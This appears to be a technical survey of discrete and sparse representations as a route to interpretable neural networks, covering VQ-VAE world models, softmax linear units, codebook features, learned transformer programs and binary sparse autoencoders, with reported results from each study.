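- An enemy may go left or right. A distribution over a fixed list of values can give each outcome its own probability, whereas a single Gaussian has to spread itself over both and everything in between.
- Written out as 1,024 zeros and ones, the state has only 32 ones, and this sparsity may help the agent to generalise.
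- The straight-through estimator leaves out a term that would otherwise rescale the gradient, so gradients may be less likely to explode or vanish.
- Atari games change abruptly, for instance when an object disappears or the player enters a new room, and discrete variables may suit abrupt changes.

### Discreteness, sparsity or size

Meyer, White and Machado (2023), in *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, tested some of these possibilities in simple grid worlds where an agent has to reach a goal, sometimes by passing through a gap in a wall or unlocking a door with a key. They trained three kinds of autoencoder on the agent's view: one with dense continuous states, one with sparse continuous states, and a VQ-VAE. They then trained world models on each kind of state and compared the predicted positions with the real ones over 30 steps.

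In an empty room, continuous and discrete states both gave nearly perfect predictions. In the two harder worlds, discrete states were clearly better, and the models with continuous states had trouble predicting rare events, such as the agent crossing the gap or picking up the key. The difference disappeared when Meyer and colleagues made the world models larger, so a larger network could learn from continuous states what a small one had learned from discrete states.

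Meyer and colleagues then tested whether the form of the state matters when its content is held fixed. A chosen code can reach the next network either as its code vector, a list of 64 real numbers, or as a one-hot vector, a list of 64 entries with a 1 in the chosen code's place and 0 elsewhere. Both forms are discrete and carry the same information, and in this experiment they had the same length. Predictions were far better with the one-hot version, so neither discreteness nor a larger number of dimensions can explain the advantage on its own, at least in these worlds. Meyer and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the states being sparse and binary, though they did not test those two properties separately.

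Another possible reading is that one-hot vectors represent uncertainty better than code vectors do. If a network is unsure between two codes, the average of their one-hot vectors still shows which two they are, but the average of their code vectors may lie closest to a third. That would fit the first explanation from Hafner and colleagues. The world models in these experiments had a separate mechanism for choosing among possible outcomes, which should have reduced the problem but may not have removed it.

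A further experiment was on continual learning, in which the layout of the world changed at intervals and the agent had to adapt. The table gives the average reward per layout, with 95% confidence intervals:

| State | Wall with a gap | Key and door |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned from reward alone | 28 ± 5 | 14 ± 2 |
| Dense, continuous | 382 ± 33 | 866 ± 94 |
| Sparse, continuous | 574 ± 57 | 1,033 ± 130 |
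| Discrete, one-hot | 674 ± 21 | 1,324 ± 64 |

In one world, the sparse continuous states improved on the dense states about two-thirds as much as the discrete states did. In the other, they improved about a third as much, and that improvement was within the margin of error. So sparsity probably explains a good part of the benefit of discrete states for an agent that has to keep adapting. It explains less of the benefit for prediction, because the world models with sparse continuous states failed on the same rare events as those with dense ones.

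The rewards in the table don't reflect that the VQ-VAE learned its states more slowly than the other autoencoders, because Meyer and colleagues gave the autoencoders a head start over the agents. When the agents and autoencoders started learning together, the agent with discrete states did worst of the three. Meyer and colleagues argue that a long-lived agent would soon make up for the slow start by adapting faster. The worlds were also grids, which suit discrete states, although the Atari results suggest that the advantage isn't limited to grids.

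Nobody has tested how much of DreamerV2's results the other two explanations, smoother gradients and a better match to abrupt changes, account for. But the results for image generators and agents probably differ because the two need different information. Images depend on fine gradations of colour and texture, which a short code discards. An agent needs yes-or-no facts, such as whether it holds the key, and a small world model may work better without the finer visual detail.

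### Whether the codes mean anything

Discrete states that help an agent would be especially valuable if people could also read them. The earliest test is fairly encouraging. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a VQ-VAE on recorded speech without any text, using 128 possible codes and 25 codes per second. They then labelled each code with the phoneme (speech sound) that most often accompanied it. With 41 phonemes to choose from, these labels were right for 49.3% of time steps, compared with 7.2% for always guessing the most common phoneme. Codes taken from one speaker could also produce the same words in another speaker's voice, so they had captured what someone said more than how it sounded. The labels were still wrong about half the time, perhaps partly because a code's meaning depends on the codes before it. The speech experiments included no matching continuous model, so they don't show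 how much using discrete codes reduced performance.

Image codes appear much less legible. Mentzer and colleagues note that researchers often describe such codes as semantically meaningful, and they tested this claim in a small study. They decoded randomly chosen codes, repeated one code across a whole picture, and joined the codes for the top half of one photograph to those for the bottom half of another. They found no evidence that any code stood for a fixed visual concept, either in the learned codebook or in the fixed rounding grid. Random codes produced a jumble of patches, and the decoder blended the two half-photographs smoothly at the join. A code's appearance therefore depends on its neighbours and on the decoder. The two methods also perform almost identically, which supports this conclusion because the rounding grid has no learned codes that could hold a meaning.

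The most direct test on agents was also negative. In *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) examined the codes of world models in Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers resources and makes tools. They argue that legible codes must be consistent, unique and able to separate concepts. The codes they studied were inconsistent and not guaranteed to be unique, and vector quantisation did little to separate concepts. They suggest that vector quantisation may be fundamentally insufficient for making a model interpretable. One game can't establish that for every design, and Tamkin and colleagues got better results with codebooks inside language models, but the study is evidence against the assumption that a codebook becomes readable without further effort.

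Some remedies for collapse may make codes harder to interpret. If a model uses 1,024 codes equally often, each one covers about 0.1% of all image patches, whatever the patches show. Common material such as clear sky would then be split among many codes, while different kinds of rare object would be grouped under the same code. As with balanced binary units, this uses the codes efficiently, but it would tend to produce the duplicated and inconsistent meanings that make a codebook hard to label.

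## The first language models altered so that they could be read, 2022 to 2023

Most earlier discrete networks were legible only as a by-product, if at all, but in 2022 researchers began to alter transformers so that people could read them. Three designs from 2022 and 2023 restrict the internal state to very different degrees. Softmax linear units only discourage superposition, codebook features replace a layer's output with a few discrete codes, and transformer programs turn almost the whole network into Python code.

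### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the non-linear function in a transformer's MLP blocks. They worked at Anthropic, an AI company, and had made little progress in interpreting MLP neurons because so many were polysemantic. The function they replaced, GELU, multiplies each neuron's input *x* by roughly sigmoid(1.7*x*), so a neuron's output depends only on its own input. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, uses a softmax over the whole layer instead:

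$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x).$$

The softmax gives each neuron a share of a total of 1, with larger shares for larger inputs, and each input is multiplied by its share. The inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) become about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A feature with its own neuron is therefore almost unchanged, but one spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. This encourages the network to give features their own neurons, although the activations stay continuous.

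With SoLU alone, models performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the drop was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by following the SoLU with a LayerNorm, an operation that rescales a layer's activations to a standard overall size. With this addition, models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models of 0.95 to 1.05 times their size, and training was less than 1% slower.

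To measure legibility, "Softmax Linear Units" compared 60 neurons from an ordinary model with 60 from a SoLU model at each of five sizes. Evaluators from the research team spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading about 20 passages that strongly activated it, without knowing which model it came from. They marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% in the ordinary models to about 60% in the SoLU models. In the 64-layer, 50-billion-parameter model it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be chance. One possible reason for the smaller rise is that neurons in larger models represent more sophisticated concepts, which take more than two minutes to recognise.

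A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so SoLU accounted for only part of the gain. The new models let the researchers interpret neurons in the first MLP layer, where they had previously made almost no progress. For example, they found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

### Features that the evaluators could not see

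The LayerNorm that restored performance also undid part of what SoLU was for. Because it rescales the whole layer, it cancels the softmax's denominator:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)) = \mathrm{LN}(x \cdot e^{x}).$$

The denominator shrinks a feature that is spread over many neurons. This changes the activations the evaluators examined, which came before the LayerNorm, but not what the rest of the network receives. The exponential still favours large activations, so some pressure towards one feature per neuron remains.

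One of the researchers examined a neuron in a SoLU model that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". He sorted about a thousand examples taken before and after the LayerNorm. Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and not blinded, but it suggests that other features were passing through the layer as small activations. If so, SoLU models performed as well as ordinary ones partly because the LayerNorm still allowed superposition.

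Some readers worried more generally that if researchers demand a readable network that performs as well as an ordinary one, they may get a network that looks simple on the surface but does its real computation where they are not looking. Researchers could also select for this unintentionally by keeping only the designs that look readable. Representing more features lowers the loss, and that alone can lead training to use any channel that remains open, even though nothing in SoLU's training rewards misleading a reader.

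Elhage and colleagues reply that SoLU still lets them understand many more features than before. That is a good reason to use it in research, but the danger remains, and they warn that someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could wrongly believe they understood everything. They later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure of legibility. A neuron's strongest activations may share one meaning while its weaker ones do not, especially if the design was chosen to make the strongest ones look consistent.

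### One active neuron at a time

An obvious remedy is to force the small activations to zero. Another Anthropic team even trained models in which only one neuron in a layer could be active at a time (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity*). This made superposition impossible, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

Bricken and colleagues used a small example to explain why a model can predict better when a neuron has two meanings. A layer has a single on-or-off neuron and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, only one of which is present at a time. Each feature determines the next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, for a lower loss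 of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The researchers concluded that changes to the architecture could not produce fully readable language models, and turned to sparse autoencoders, which analyse a model after training.

The example depends on the layer having fewer neurons than features, since a layer with one neuron per feature could reach a loss of zero. This shortage is realistic, because language probably has far more features than any layer has neurons. A codebook eases the shortage because it can hold many more codes than the layer has neurons. Alex Tamkin, who also contributed to *Towards Monosemanticity*, published results on codebooks in language models the same month.

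### How codebook features work

Tamkin and colleagues start from a trained transformer and insert codebooks, usually of 10,000 codes each. A codebook can go after each attention head or after each MLP block, in both cases before the output joins the residual stream. It compares the activation vector *a* with every code *c*ᵢ by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between them:

$$\mathrm{sim}(a, c_i) = \frac{a \cdot c_i}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert c_i \rVert}.$$

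The layer then passes on the sum of the *k* most similar codes instead of *a*. Suppose the codes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and the activation is (3, 1). The cosine similarities are 0.95, 0.32 and 0.89. With *k* = 1 the output is (1, 0), and with *k* = 2 it is (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1). An activation of (6, 2) would give the same outputs, because cosine similarity ignores length. A codebook therefore discards an activation's length and keeps only an approximation of its direction.

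The researchers then fine-tune the whole network on the sum of two losses. The first is the ordinary language-modelling loss, whose gradient they pass back through the choice of codes with a straight-through estimator. The second is the mean squared difference between each codebook's input and output. Without the second loss, the codes could keep growing, because their length doesn't affect which ones are chosen. It adjusts only the codes, because letting it change the activations damaged the model's capabilities. It is the same as a VQ-VAE's codebook loss, but they use no commitment loss.

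Codebooks address the worry about hidden features more directly, because codes that are not chosen contribute nothing. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that a feature could still be spread over a combination of codes, or that one code could stand for several features, but they argue that selection by cosine similarity makes elaborate combinations difficult. These arguments apply only to the parts of the network that have codebooks. In their main language model, those parts are the attention heads, and the MLP blocks still add continuous vectors to the residual stream.

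### A test with known states

To check whether codes match real features, Tamkin and colleagues needed data whose features they knew. They generated it with a finite-state machine, a system that moves between a fixed set of states. Theirs had 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, and from each it moved to one of ten others with equal probability. They trained a four-layer transformer on the resulting strings of digits and measured how often the model generated transitions that the machine allows.

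| Codebooks | Codes chosen (*k*) | Loss | Valid transitions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 1.179 | 96.8% |
| Attention only | 1 | 1.180 | 96.4% |
| Attention and MLP | 1 | 1.269 | 63.7% |
| Attention and MLP | 4 | 1.204 | 76.3% |
| Attention and MLP | 16 | 1.183 | 91.5% |
| Attention and MLP | 128 | 1.178 | 95.8% |

Attention codebooks barely reduced performance here. With a single code everywhere, the model lost a third of the valid transitions, and increasing *k*, the number of codes chosen, recovered nearly all of them. The codebooks also varied in size between 2,000 and 20,000 codes, so *k* may not explain the whole recovery.

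The total losses understate how much worse the one-code model performed. About 1.15 of the loss is unavoidable because no model can predict which of the ten possible states comes next. The avoidable part roughly quadrupled, from about 0.03 in the ordinary model to about 0.12 in the one-code model.

Many codes in the one-code model matched the machine's states. One code in the third MLP layer fired on the 0 of state 40. When Tamkin and colleagues used such codes to detect states, the codes had an average precision of 97.1%, where precision is the share of a code's firings that occurred when the machine was in the matching state. The best individual neurons, set to catch the same share of cases, averaged 70.5%. Other codes identified a state together with the first digit of the next one. There were 686 such combinations but only 128 neurons in a layer, so the codes had separated features that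 could not each have had their own neuron.

The codes also controlled the predictions. When the researchers replaced the MLP codes for one state with those for another, the model's predictions changed almost entirely to those of the new state. Changing a single MLP layer had much less effect, so information about the state was stored in several layers.

In later layers, several states often shared a code. These states tended to have similar next-token predictions, so merging them did little harm. The toy example in *Towards Monosemanticity* suggests that such merging should occur, since training a model to predict tokens favors keeping features apart only when doing so improves its predictions.

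These are among the clearest signs of legibility in any codebook model, but they come from the version that got more than a third of its transitions wrong. The version with 128 codes performed almost as well as the ordinary model, but Tamkin and colleagues did not report how precise its codes were.

### The cost in a 410-million-parameter model

For real text, they fine-tuned the 410-million-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open language models, on Wikipedia articles. This version has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each. The last two columns below were calculated from the published figures. The equivalent sizes are rough because they come from a straight line through the two ordinary models, with size on a logarithmic scale. The 60 million figure is especially rough because it lies well outside the range of those two models' sizes.

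| Model | Loss | Tokens predicted correctly | Codes chosen per token | Equivalent ordinary model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, 410 million parameters | 2.41 | 50.5% | | 410 million |
| Ordinary, 160 million parameters | 2.72 | 46.8% | | 160 million |
| Attention codebooks, *k* = 8 | 2.74 | 46.7% | 3,072 | 150 million |
| Attention codebooks, *k* = 64 | 2.55 | 48.4% | 24,576 | 270 million |
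| MLP codebooks, *k* = 100 | 3.03 | 42.5% | 2,400 | 60 million |
| MLP codebooks in 16 groups, *k* = 64 each | 2.57 | 48.5% | 24,576 | 250 million |

The main model, with eight codes per attention head, performs slightly worse than an ordinary model 2.6 times smaller. With 64 codes per head, the factor falls to about 1.5. MLP codebooks reduced performance much more until the researchers split each MLP output into 16 pieces and gave each piece its own codebook. They also trained those codebooks with a learning rate ten times higher, so the improvement did not come only from the extra codes.

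The two best models use the same number of codes per token, 24,576, and have almost the same loss. The grouped MLP model replaces each layer's 1,024 continuous numbers with 1,024 codes. Each code is easier to interpret than a continuous number, but a person would have just as many to read.

Tamkin and colleagues did not train a 410-million-parameter model with codebooks on both the attention heads and the MLP blocks. Their finite-state machine results suggest that such a model would perform worse than one with either kind alone, since adding MLP codebooks caused nearly all of the drop in performance there. On children's stories, a model with MLP codebooks of 100 codes matched the fine-tuned ordinary model's loss of 1.57, but it had only one layer.

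Codebooks also slow a model down, because each one compares its input with thousands of codes. The 410-million-parameter model generated 69% fewer tokens per second with a simple implementation, and 51% fewer with FAISS, a library for fast similarity search. The slowdown was smaller in a 70-million-parameter model, at 51% and 35%. Better software might reduce these figures.

### Training difficulty and capacity

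Tamkin and colleagues also trained variants of the attention models to see which parts of the method mattered. The figures for text are the share of tokens predicted correctly, and those for the finite-state machine are the share of valid transitions. The Wikipedia model scores 46.2% here, compared with 46.7% in the main results.

| Variant | Children's stories | Finite-state machine | Wikipedia |
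| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 57.9% | 96.4% | 46.2% |
| Starting from random weights | 55.7% | 52.4% | 38.5% |
| Training only the codebooks | 47.1% | 58.5% | 31.2% |
| Training only the codebooks, to copy their inputs | 51.7% | 43.4% | 28.4% |

Starting from random weights lowered accuracy on every task. Pythia's earlier training makes the drop on Wikipedia hard to interpret, so the finite-state machine is a better test. The starting model there had presumably been trained only on the same kind of digit strings, yet the share of valid transitions fell from 96.4% to 52.4%. A good solution was clearly possible with the bottleneck, but training from scratch did not find it, at least in the time allowed.

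The last two rows show that the rest of the network has to adapt. With the original weights frozen, no codebook could represent the existing activations well enough. Fine-tuning must therefore have changed the model's internal representations, so findings about a codebook model may not hold for the original model.

Choosing 64 codes instead of 8 reduced the loss, which shows that capacity also matters. Tamkin and colleagues did not train the 64-code model for longer or from a better starting point, so its remaining loss gap of 0.14 could come from limited capacity or from how it was trained.

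### What the codes stand for

In the Wikipedia model, the researchers found codes for months that follow a preposition, names that begin with B and units of area. They wrote simple text-search patterns for some of these features and used them to compare codes with neurons. The codes' average precision was over 30% higher than the best neurons'. This comparison favours the codes somewhat, because the researchers chose codes that already looked interpretable and wrote the patterns to fit them.

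The researchers did not measure what share of all codes is interpretable. Most codes in the one-layer models made sense to them, but many in larger models did not. According to a summary for the Stanford AI Lab blog, many codes in the 24-layer model look uninterpretable at a glance, and it is unclear whether more effort would reveal their meaning. Even a meaningful code can fire in an unexpected place. For example, one code for fighting fired on the word "the" in a sentence about a quarrel, but not on "quarrel" itself.

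Steering gives stronger evidence that some codes have the meanings assigned to them. The researchers looked for codes that were active on more than half the tokens in a passage and seemed to correspond to its topic. They then switched these codes on while the Wikipedia model was writing. In each attention head that had a topic code, they replaced either one or all eight of the head's active codes. The table shows how many of the generated texts mentioned the topic.

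| Topic | No steering | One code replaced | All eight replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video games | 2.5% | 55% | 75% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90% |
| Songs | 20% | 32.5% | 85% |

The effect is large, though the test is crude. Every figure is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests only 40 texts per condition. A text counted as about football if it contained a word such as "player" or "league", and about video games if it contained "game". The test also included no comparison with steering an ordinary model, so the results show that the codes influence the topic but not that discreteness made steering easier.

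### Later work on codebooks

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a larger language model, but later studies have borrowed parts of the idea. Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Ablating Transformers*, object that codebooks make a model slower and that the evidence for their legibility is mostly qualitative. They trained a three-million-parameter model on children's stories, simultaneously with all its units and with only the few that learned gates selected as most relevant. After training they removed the gates, which left an ordinary transformer that runs at full speed.

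Ferrao and colleagues report more specialised neurons and no significant loss of performance, although activations were less sparse overall than in the ordinary model. The method may make a small model easier to interpret. But the finished model's activations are continuous, so the result provides little evidence of how much discrete states reduce performance.

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) uses a codebook to analyse models such as RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. In its film-review experiment, the method assigned the word "entertainment" to one code in a negative review and to another in a positive one. Negative reviews supplied 91% of the tokens assigned to the first code, and positive reviews supplied 97% of those assigned to the second. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, average purity was lower, at 0.60 to 0.76, but still above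 chance.

### Transformers that become Python programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, went furthest towards full legibility. They trained small transformers that a fixed procedure can convert into equivalent Python code. These models label or rearrange short sequences rather than write text.

An ordinary transformer's residual stream mixes the contributions of all its components. In a transformer program, the stream is a list of separate named variables. It starts with only the token and its position. Each component reads a few chosen variables and writes its result to a new one, so nothing is overwritten. Most variables are categorical, with a fixed number of possible values, and the rest are whole numbers within a known range.

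The components are equally restricted:

- A categorical attention head has a rule that pairs each value of one variable with a single value of another. It finds the nearest position that matches and copies a value from it.
- A numerical attention head adds up values from all matching positions, which lets it count.
- An MLP is a lookup table with two inputs.

Friedman and colleagues use Gumbel-softmax to learn which variables each component reads and which rule it applies. They lower the temperature from 3 to 0.01 during training, so that soft mixtures of options gradually become discrete choices. Only the final step, which scores the possible answers, keeps continuous weights.

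They tested the method on seven small algorithmic tasks, mostly with sequences of up to eight tokens. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) repeated these tests and included two new addition tasks, training 2,160 models in all. They also counted how often the whole answer was right. The table gives the best programs from each study.

| Task | Tokens correct, 2023 | Tokens correct, 2026 | Whole answers correct, 2026 |
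| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count each token's occurrences | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sort | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Check brackets of one type | 99.3% | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.1% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| Count tokens that are equally frequent | 98.4% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Rank tokens by frequency | 75.7% | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Add two numbers, with position hints | | 91.5% | 39.7% |
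| Add two numbers | | 75.1% | 2.7% |

For the harder tasks, accuracy per token is very misleading. The best addition program got three-quarters of the tokens right but almost never produced a correct sum. This gap arose partly because the scoring gave credit for filler tokens after the answer.

Ordinary transformers did better on most of the original tasks. When Friedman and colleagues doubled the vocabulary and the maximum length to 16, the gap exceeded 50 percentage points in the worst case. The programs looked more competitive on real text. A program scored 76.1 on a standard measure of finding names in news articles, against 70.5 for an ordinary transformer. Programs also came within a point of the ordinary transformer on three of four text-classification tasks. But a simple classifier that ignores word order was almost as good on those three, so those tasks hardly test what a transformer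 can do.

#### A correct program that training cannot find

Friedman and colleagues attribute most of the failures to training. Reversing a sequence takes only two layers with one attention head each, and they could write the correct program by hand. Training from random weights on the larger version of this task reached only about 24% accuracy. Since a perfect program existed within the same restrictions, the shortfall came entirely from training's failure to find it. When they set the attention rules and the choice of variables by hand and trained the rest, two of three runs reached 99.9% and the third 80.8%. For three of the four attention settings, leaving just that one to chance lowered accuracy to between 14% and 44%.

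Lee and colleagues also found a large discretisation gap. Partway through training, an addition model with soft choices got 90.5% of whole answers right, but the program extracted from it at that point got only 14.2%. Continuing to train towards hard choices worked better, but final accuracy was still only 56.1%. On the task of counting equally frequent tokens, five models with different random starts all exceeded 99.8% while their choices were soft, but only one became a perfect program.

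The architecture also has limits. An attention head can test whether two values are equal, but it cannot directly test whether one position comes before another. Lee and colleagues' handwritten program for ranking by frequency therefore needs a lookup table that grows roughly as *N* to the power *V*, where *N* is the sequence length and *V* is the number of different tokens. For eight positions and six tokens, the table has about 260,000 entries.

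#### How readable the programs are

Reading the code led to at least one repair. A counting program had a perfect score on its test sample, but a search with a logic solver found that it failed on an input of seven 4s. The code showed that the program counted to seven correctly but then answered six, because no training example had required the answer seven and the program had no label for it. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five models. All five were then correct on all 335,922 possible inputs.

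Larger programs are harder to follow. Friedman and colleagues' best programs were 324 to 9,975 lines long, or 160 to 892 after automatic pruning. One program sorted sequences using rules of thumb rather than a recognisable sorting algorithm. For example, if the input contained a 1, the program made 1 a more likely answer near the start.

Lee and colleagues' frequency-ranking programs each had 96 attention and MLP components and over 2,000 lines of code. The researchers could explain individual mistakes by tracing particular inputs. In one, the program counted a token correctly, but the final scoring step weighted that count in favour of the wrong answer. The researchers could not work out the full ranking method, even though they could read every line and the inputs were at most seven tokens long.

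## Reading an ordinary model through on-or-off features, 2025 to 2026

Codebook models and transformer programs change the network itself and usually lose some performance. Post-hoc interpretability interprets a trained network's activations without changing the network. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The language model performs exactly as before, but the features don't capture everything in its activations.

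A common version, the TopK SAE, turns an activation vector *x* into an approximation

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder gives every feature in the dictionary a score. TopK keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder adds up the directions of those *k* features, each multiplied by its score. Training minimises the squared difference between *x* and the approximation. A transcoder has the same structure but approximates the computation of an MLP block, predicting the block's output from its input.

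Researchers measure how much the translation misses by patching it in, which means running the language model with the approximation in place of the real activations, and seeing how far the loss rises. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that patching one of the best SAEs of the time into a single layer usually made a model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Studying how features interact requires patching several layers at once, which may raise the loss further. In the replies, Leo Gao agreed that effective compute was the right measure. The usual alternative compares the rise in loss with the rise from deleting the activations altogether, which makes almost any SAE look good. Neel Nanda replied that the right scaling curve for converting loss into compute is hard to find, so these factors are rough.

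Using an SAE to read a model as it runs also adds parameters and computation. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) repeats another objection, that an SAE reconstructs a layer's activations without learning how the layer computes them.

### Features forced to zero or one

SAE features are sparse but continuous, and many make sense only when they are strongly active. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, give the example of a transcoder feature that fires in Python docstrings across the top 70% of its activation range, but in many kinds of text unrelated to code at lower strengths. They restricted each feature to 0 or 1 to eliminate weak activations.

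The binary version adds one step after TopK has chosen the *k* features, replacing every positive score with 1. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the activation is (3, 1). An ordinary SAE can write this exactly as 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1). The binary version can only add the two directions, which gives (2, 1), and it produces the same output for every other activation that selects those two features.

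Quirke and colleagues trained through the on-or-off step with a straight-through estimator based on the slope of a sigmoid, using a temperature of 2 to keep training stable. They also tried Gumbel-softmax, which became unstable with TopK. For the Gumbel-softmax version, they divided the features into *k* equal groups and picked the highest-scoring feature in each, a rule they call GroupMax. This improved reconstruction, even though TopK can produce every pattern that GroupMax can. The improvement therefore can't have come from extra capacity, so some of the error in the simpler binary version was a failure of training.

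They tested the method on SmolLM2, a family of small open language models, mostly on the version with 135 million parameters. The main experiments used skip-transcoders, which add a direct linear path from the MLP's input to its output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The skip path is continuous even when the features are binary, like the shortcuts in binary image networks, so the features don't have to account for everything the block does. The binary transcoders still raised the loss more than the continuous ones when patched into the model.

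To score legibility, Quirke and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3.1, write a description of each feature from 40 example passages. It then had to judge 50 passages in which the feature fired and 50 random ones in which it did not. In the detection test it said whether the feature fired anywhere in the passage, and in the fuzzing test whether it fired on a highlighted token. The score for each feature is

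$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where *TP*, *FP* and *FN* count the true positives, false positives and false negatives. A perfect judge scores 1. With equal numbers of both kinds of passage, a judge that always answered yes would score 0.67, so a score near that level says little.

In an unweighted average over features, the binary transcoders matched or beat the continuous ones in the fuzzing test at every layer and every value of *k*. But a high score can overstate how well a description fits its feature. One binary feature with perfect scores was described as responding to searching and looking for things, yet it failed to fire on several uses of "search" in the passages that Quirke and colleagues printed. The test rarely catches such near misses because random passages rarely contain them.

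### Features that are on half the time

The advantage disappeared in the 135-million-parameter model when Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature by how often it is on. In one layer, the most frequent binary feature was on for more than half of all tokens, and the researchers could find no meaning in it. No continuous feature in that layer was on for more than 10% of tokens.

A few features that fire often can dominate an average weighted by firing frequency. If 99 features each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, and one fires on 50% and scores 0.5, the plain average is about 0.90 but the weighted average is 0.57. The weighted figure is closer to what someone would find if they picked a token and tried to explain every feature active on it.

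Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information an ordinary SAE keeps in weak activations had moved into these frequent features. They didn't trace the move, but binary units carry the most information when they are on about half the time, so training a transcoder to reconstruct accurately should favor such features. The hard-to-read features also contributed to the model's performance. The researchers sorted one layer's binary features into groups by legibility, with each group firing about equally often, and switched the groups off in turn. Nearly every group had the same effect on the loss, except for two groups of very legible features, which had a larger effect.

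The result for the larger SmolLM2 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, points the other way:

| Score | Binary | Continuous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fuzzing, plain average | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Detection, plain average | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Here binary features did better even after weighting, but this was a single training run, whereas the smaller model had three per setting. Three of the continuous transcoder's scores are also no better than those of a judge that always says yes, which could mean the transcoder's training went badly. Alternatively, the frequent features may be partly a product of small models or poor training. Training was sensitive to the choice of optimiser. With Adam, the standard one, nearly all the features of the binary SAEs went unused, and the researchers had to switch to another.

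Binary features also did well at sparse probing, which tests how accurately a classifier can recognise a concept from only a few features. In the table, fine-tuning means further training to make the patched model's predictions match the original's. The standard errors range from 0.2 to 3.5 points.

| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Binary, Gumbel | Continuous, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
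| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 67.6 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

Quirke and colleagues write that the binary version did worse before fine-tuning, but their figures show this only in the first layer. The Gumbel version matched or beat the continuous one everywhere. Someone who wants a detector for a particular concept may therefore be better off with binary features, even if the full set is no easier to read.

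Quirke and colleagues don't recommend binary features for most purposes. They suspect, but say they can't prove, that polysemanticity can't be eliminated and that removing it from one place pushes it into another. If they are right, the problem extends well beyond SAEs, and making a network's features discrete only moves the illegible part elsewhere. The LayerNorm in SoLU models had already suggested something similar for a network altered before training. But one paper, with a contrary result at its larger scale, is weak evidence for such a general claim. Quirke and colleagues also propose mixing binary and continuous features, arguing that some concepts are graded and others are not.

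### Penalising frequent features

If frequent features are the problem, one can train against them. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, drop TopK and switch on every feature whose score is at or above zero. A penalty keeps the features rare:

$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where *p*ᵢ is the share of a training batch in which feature *i* is on. A feature that is on half the time adds 0.5 to the penalty, and one that is on 1% of the time adds 0.07. A second penalty discourages features from rising and falling together.

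The penalties worked as intended, and few features fired often. The table compares the binary autoencoder with a TopK SAE on two Llama 3.2 models. A language model scored each feature by describing what the tokens that activate it have in common, then judging whether the description fitted other tokens that activate it. A feature counts as interpretable here if it scored above zero, a very low threshold.

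| Model and layer | Error (× 10⁻³), SAE | Error, binary | Interpretable features, SAE | Interpretable features, binary | Mean score, SAE | Mean score, binary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1B, layer 5 | 2 | 4 | 2,614 | 2,249 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
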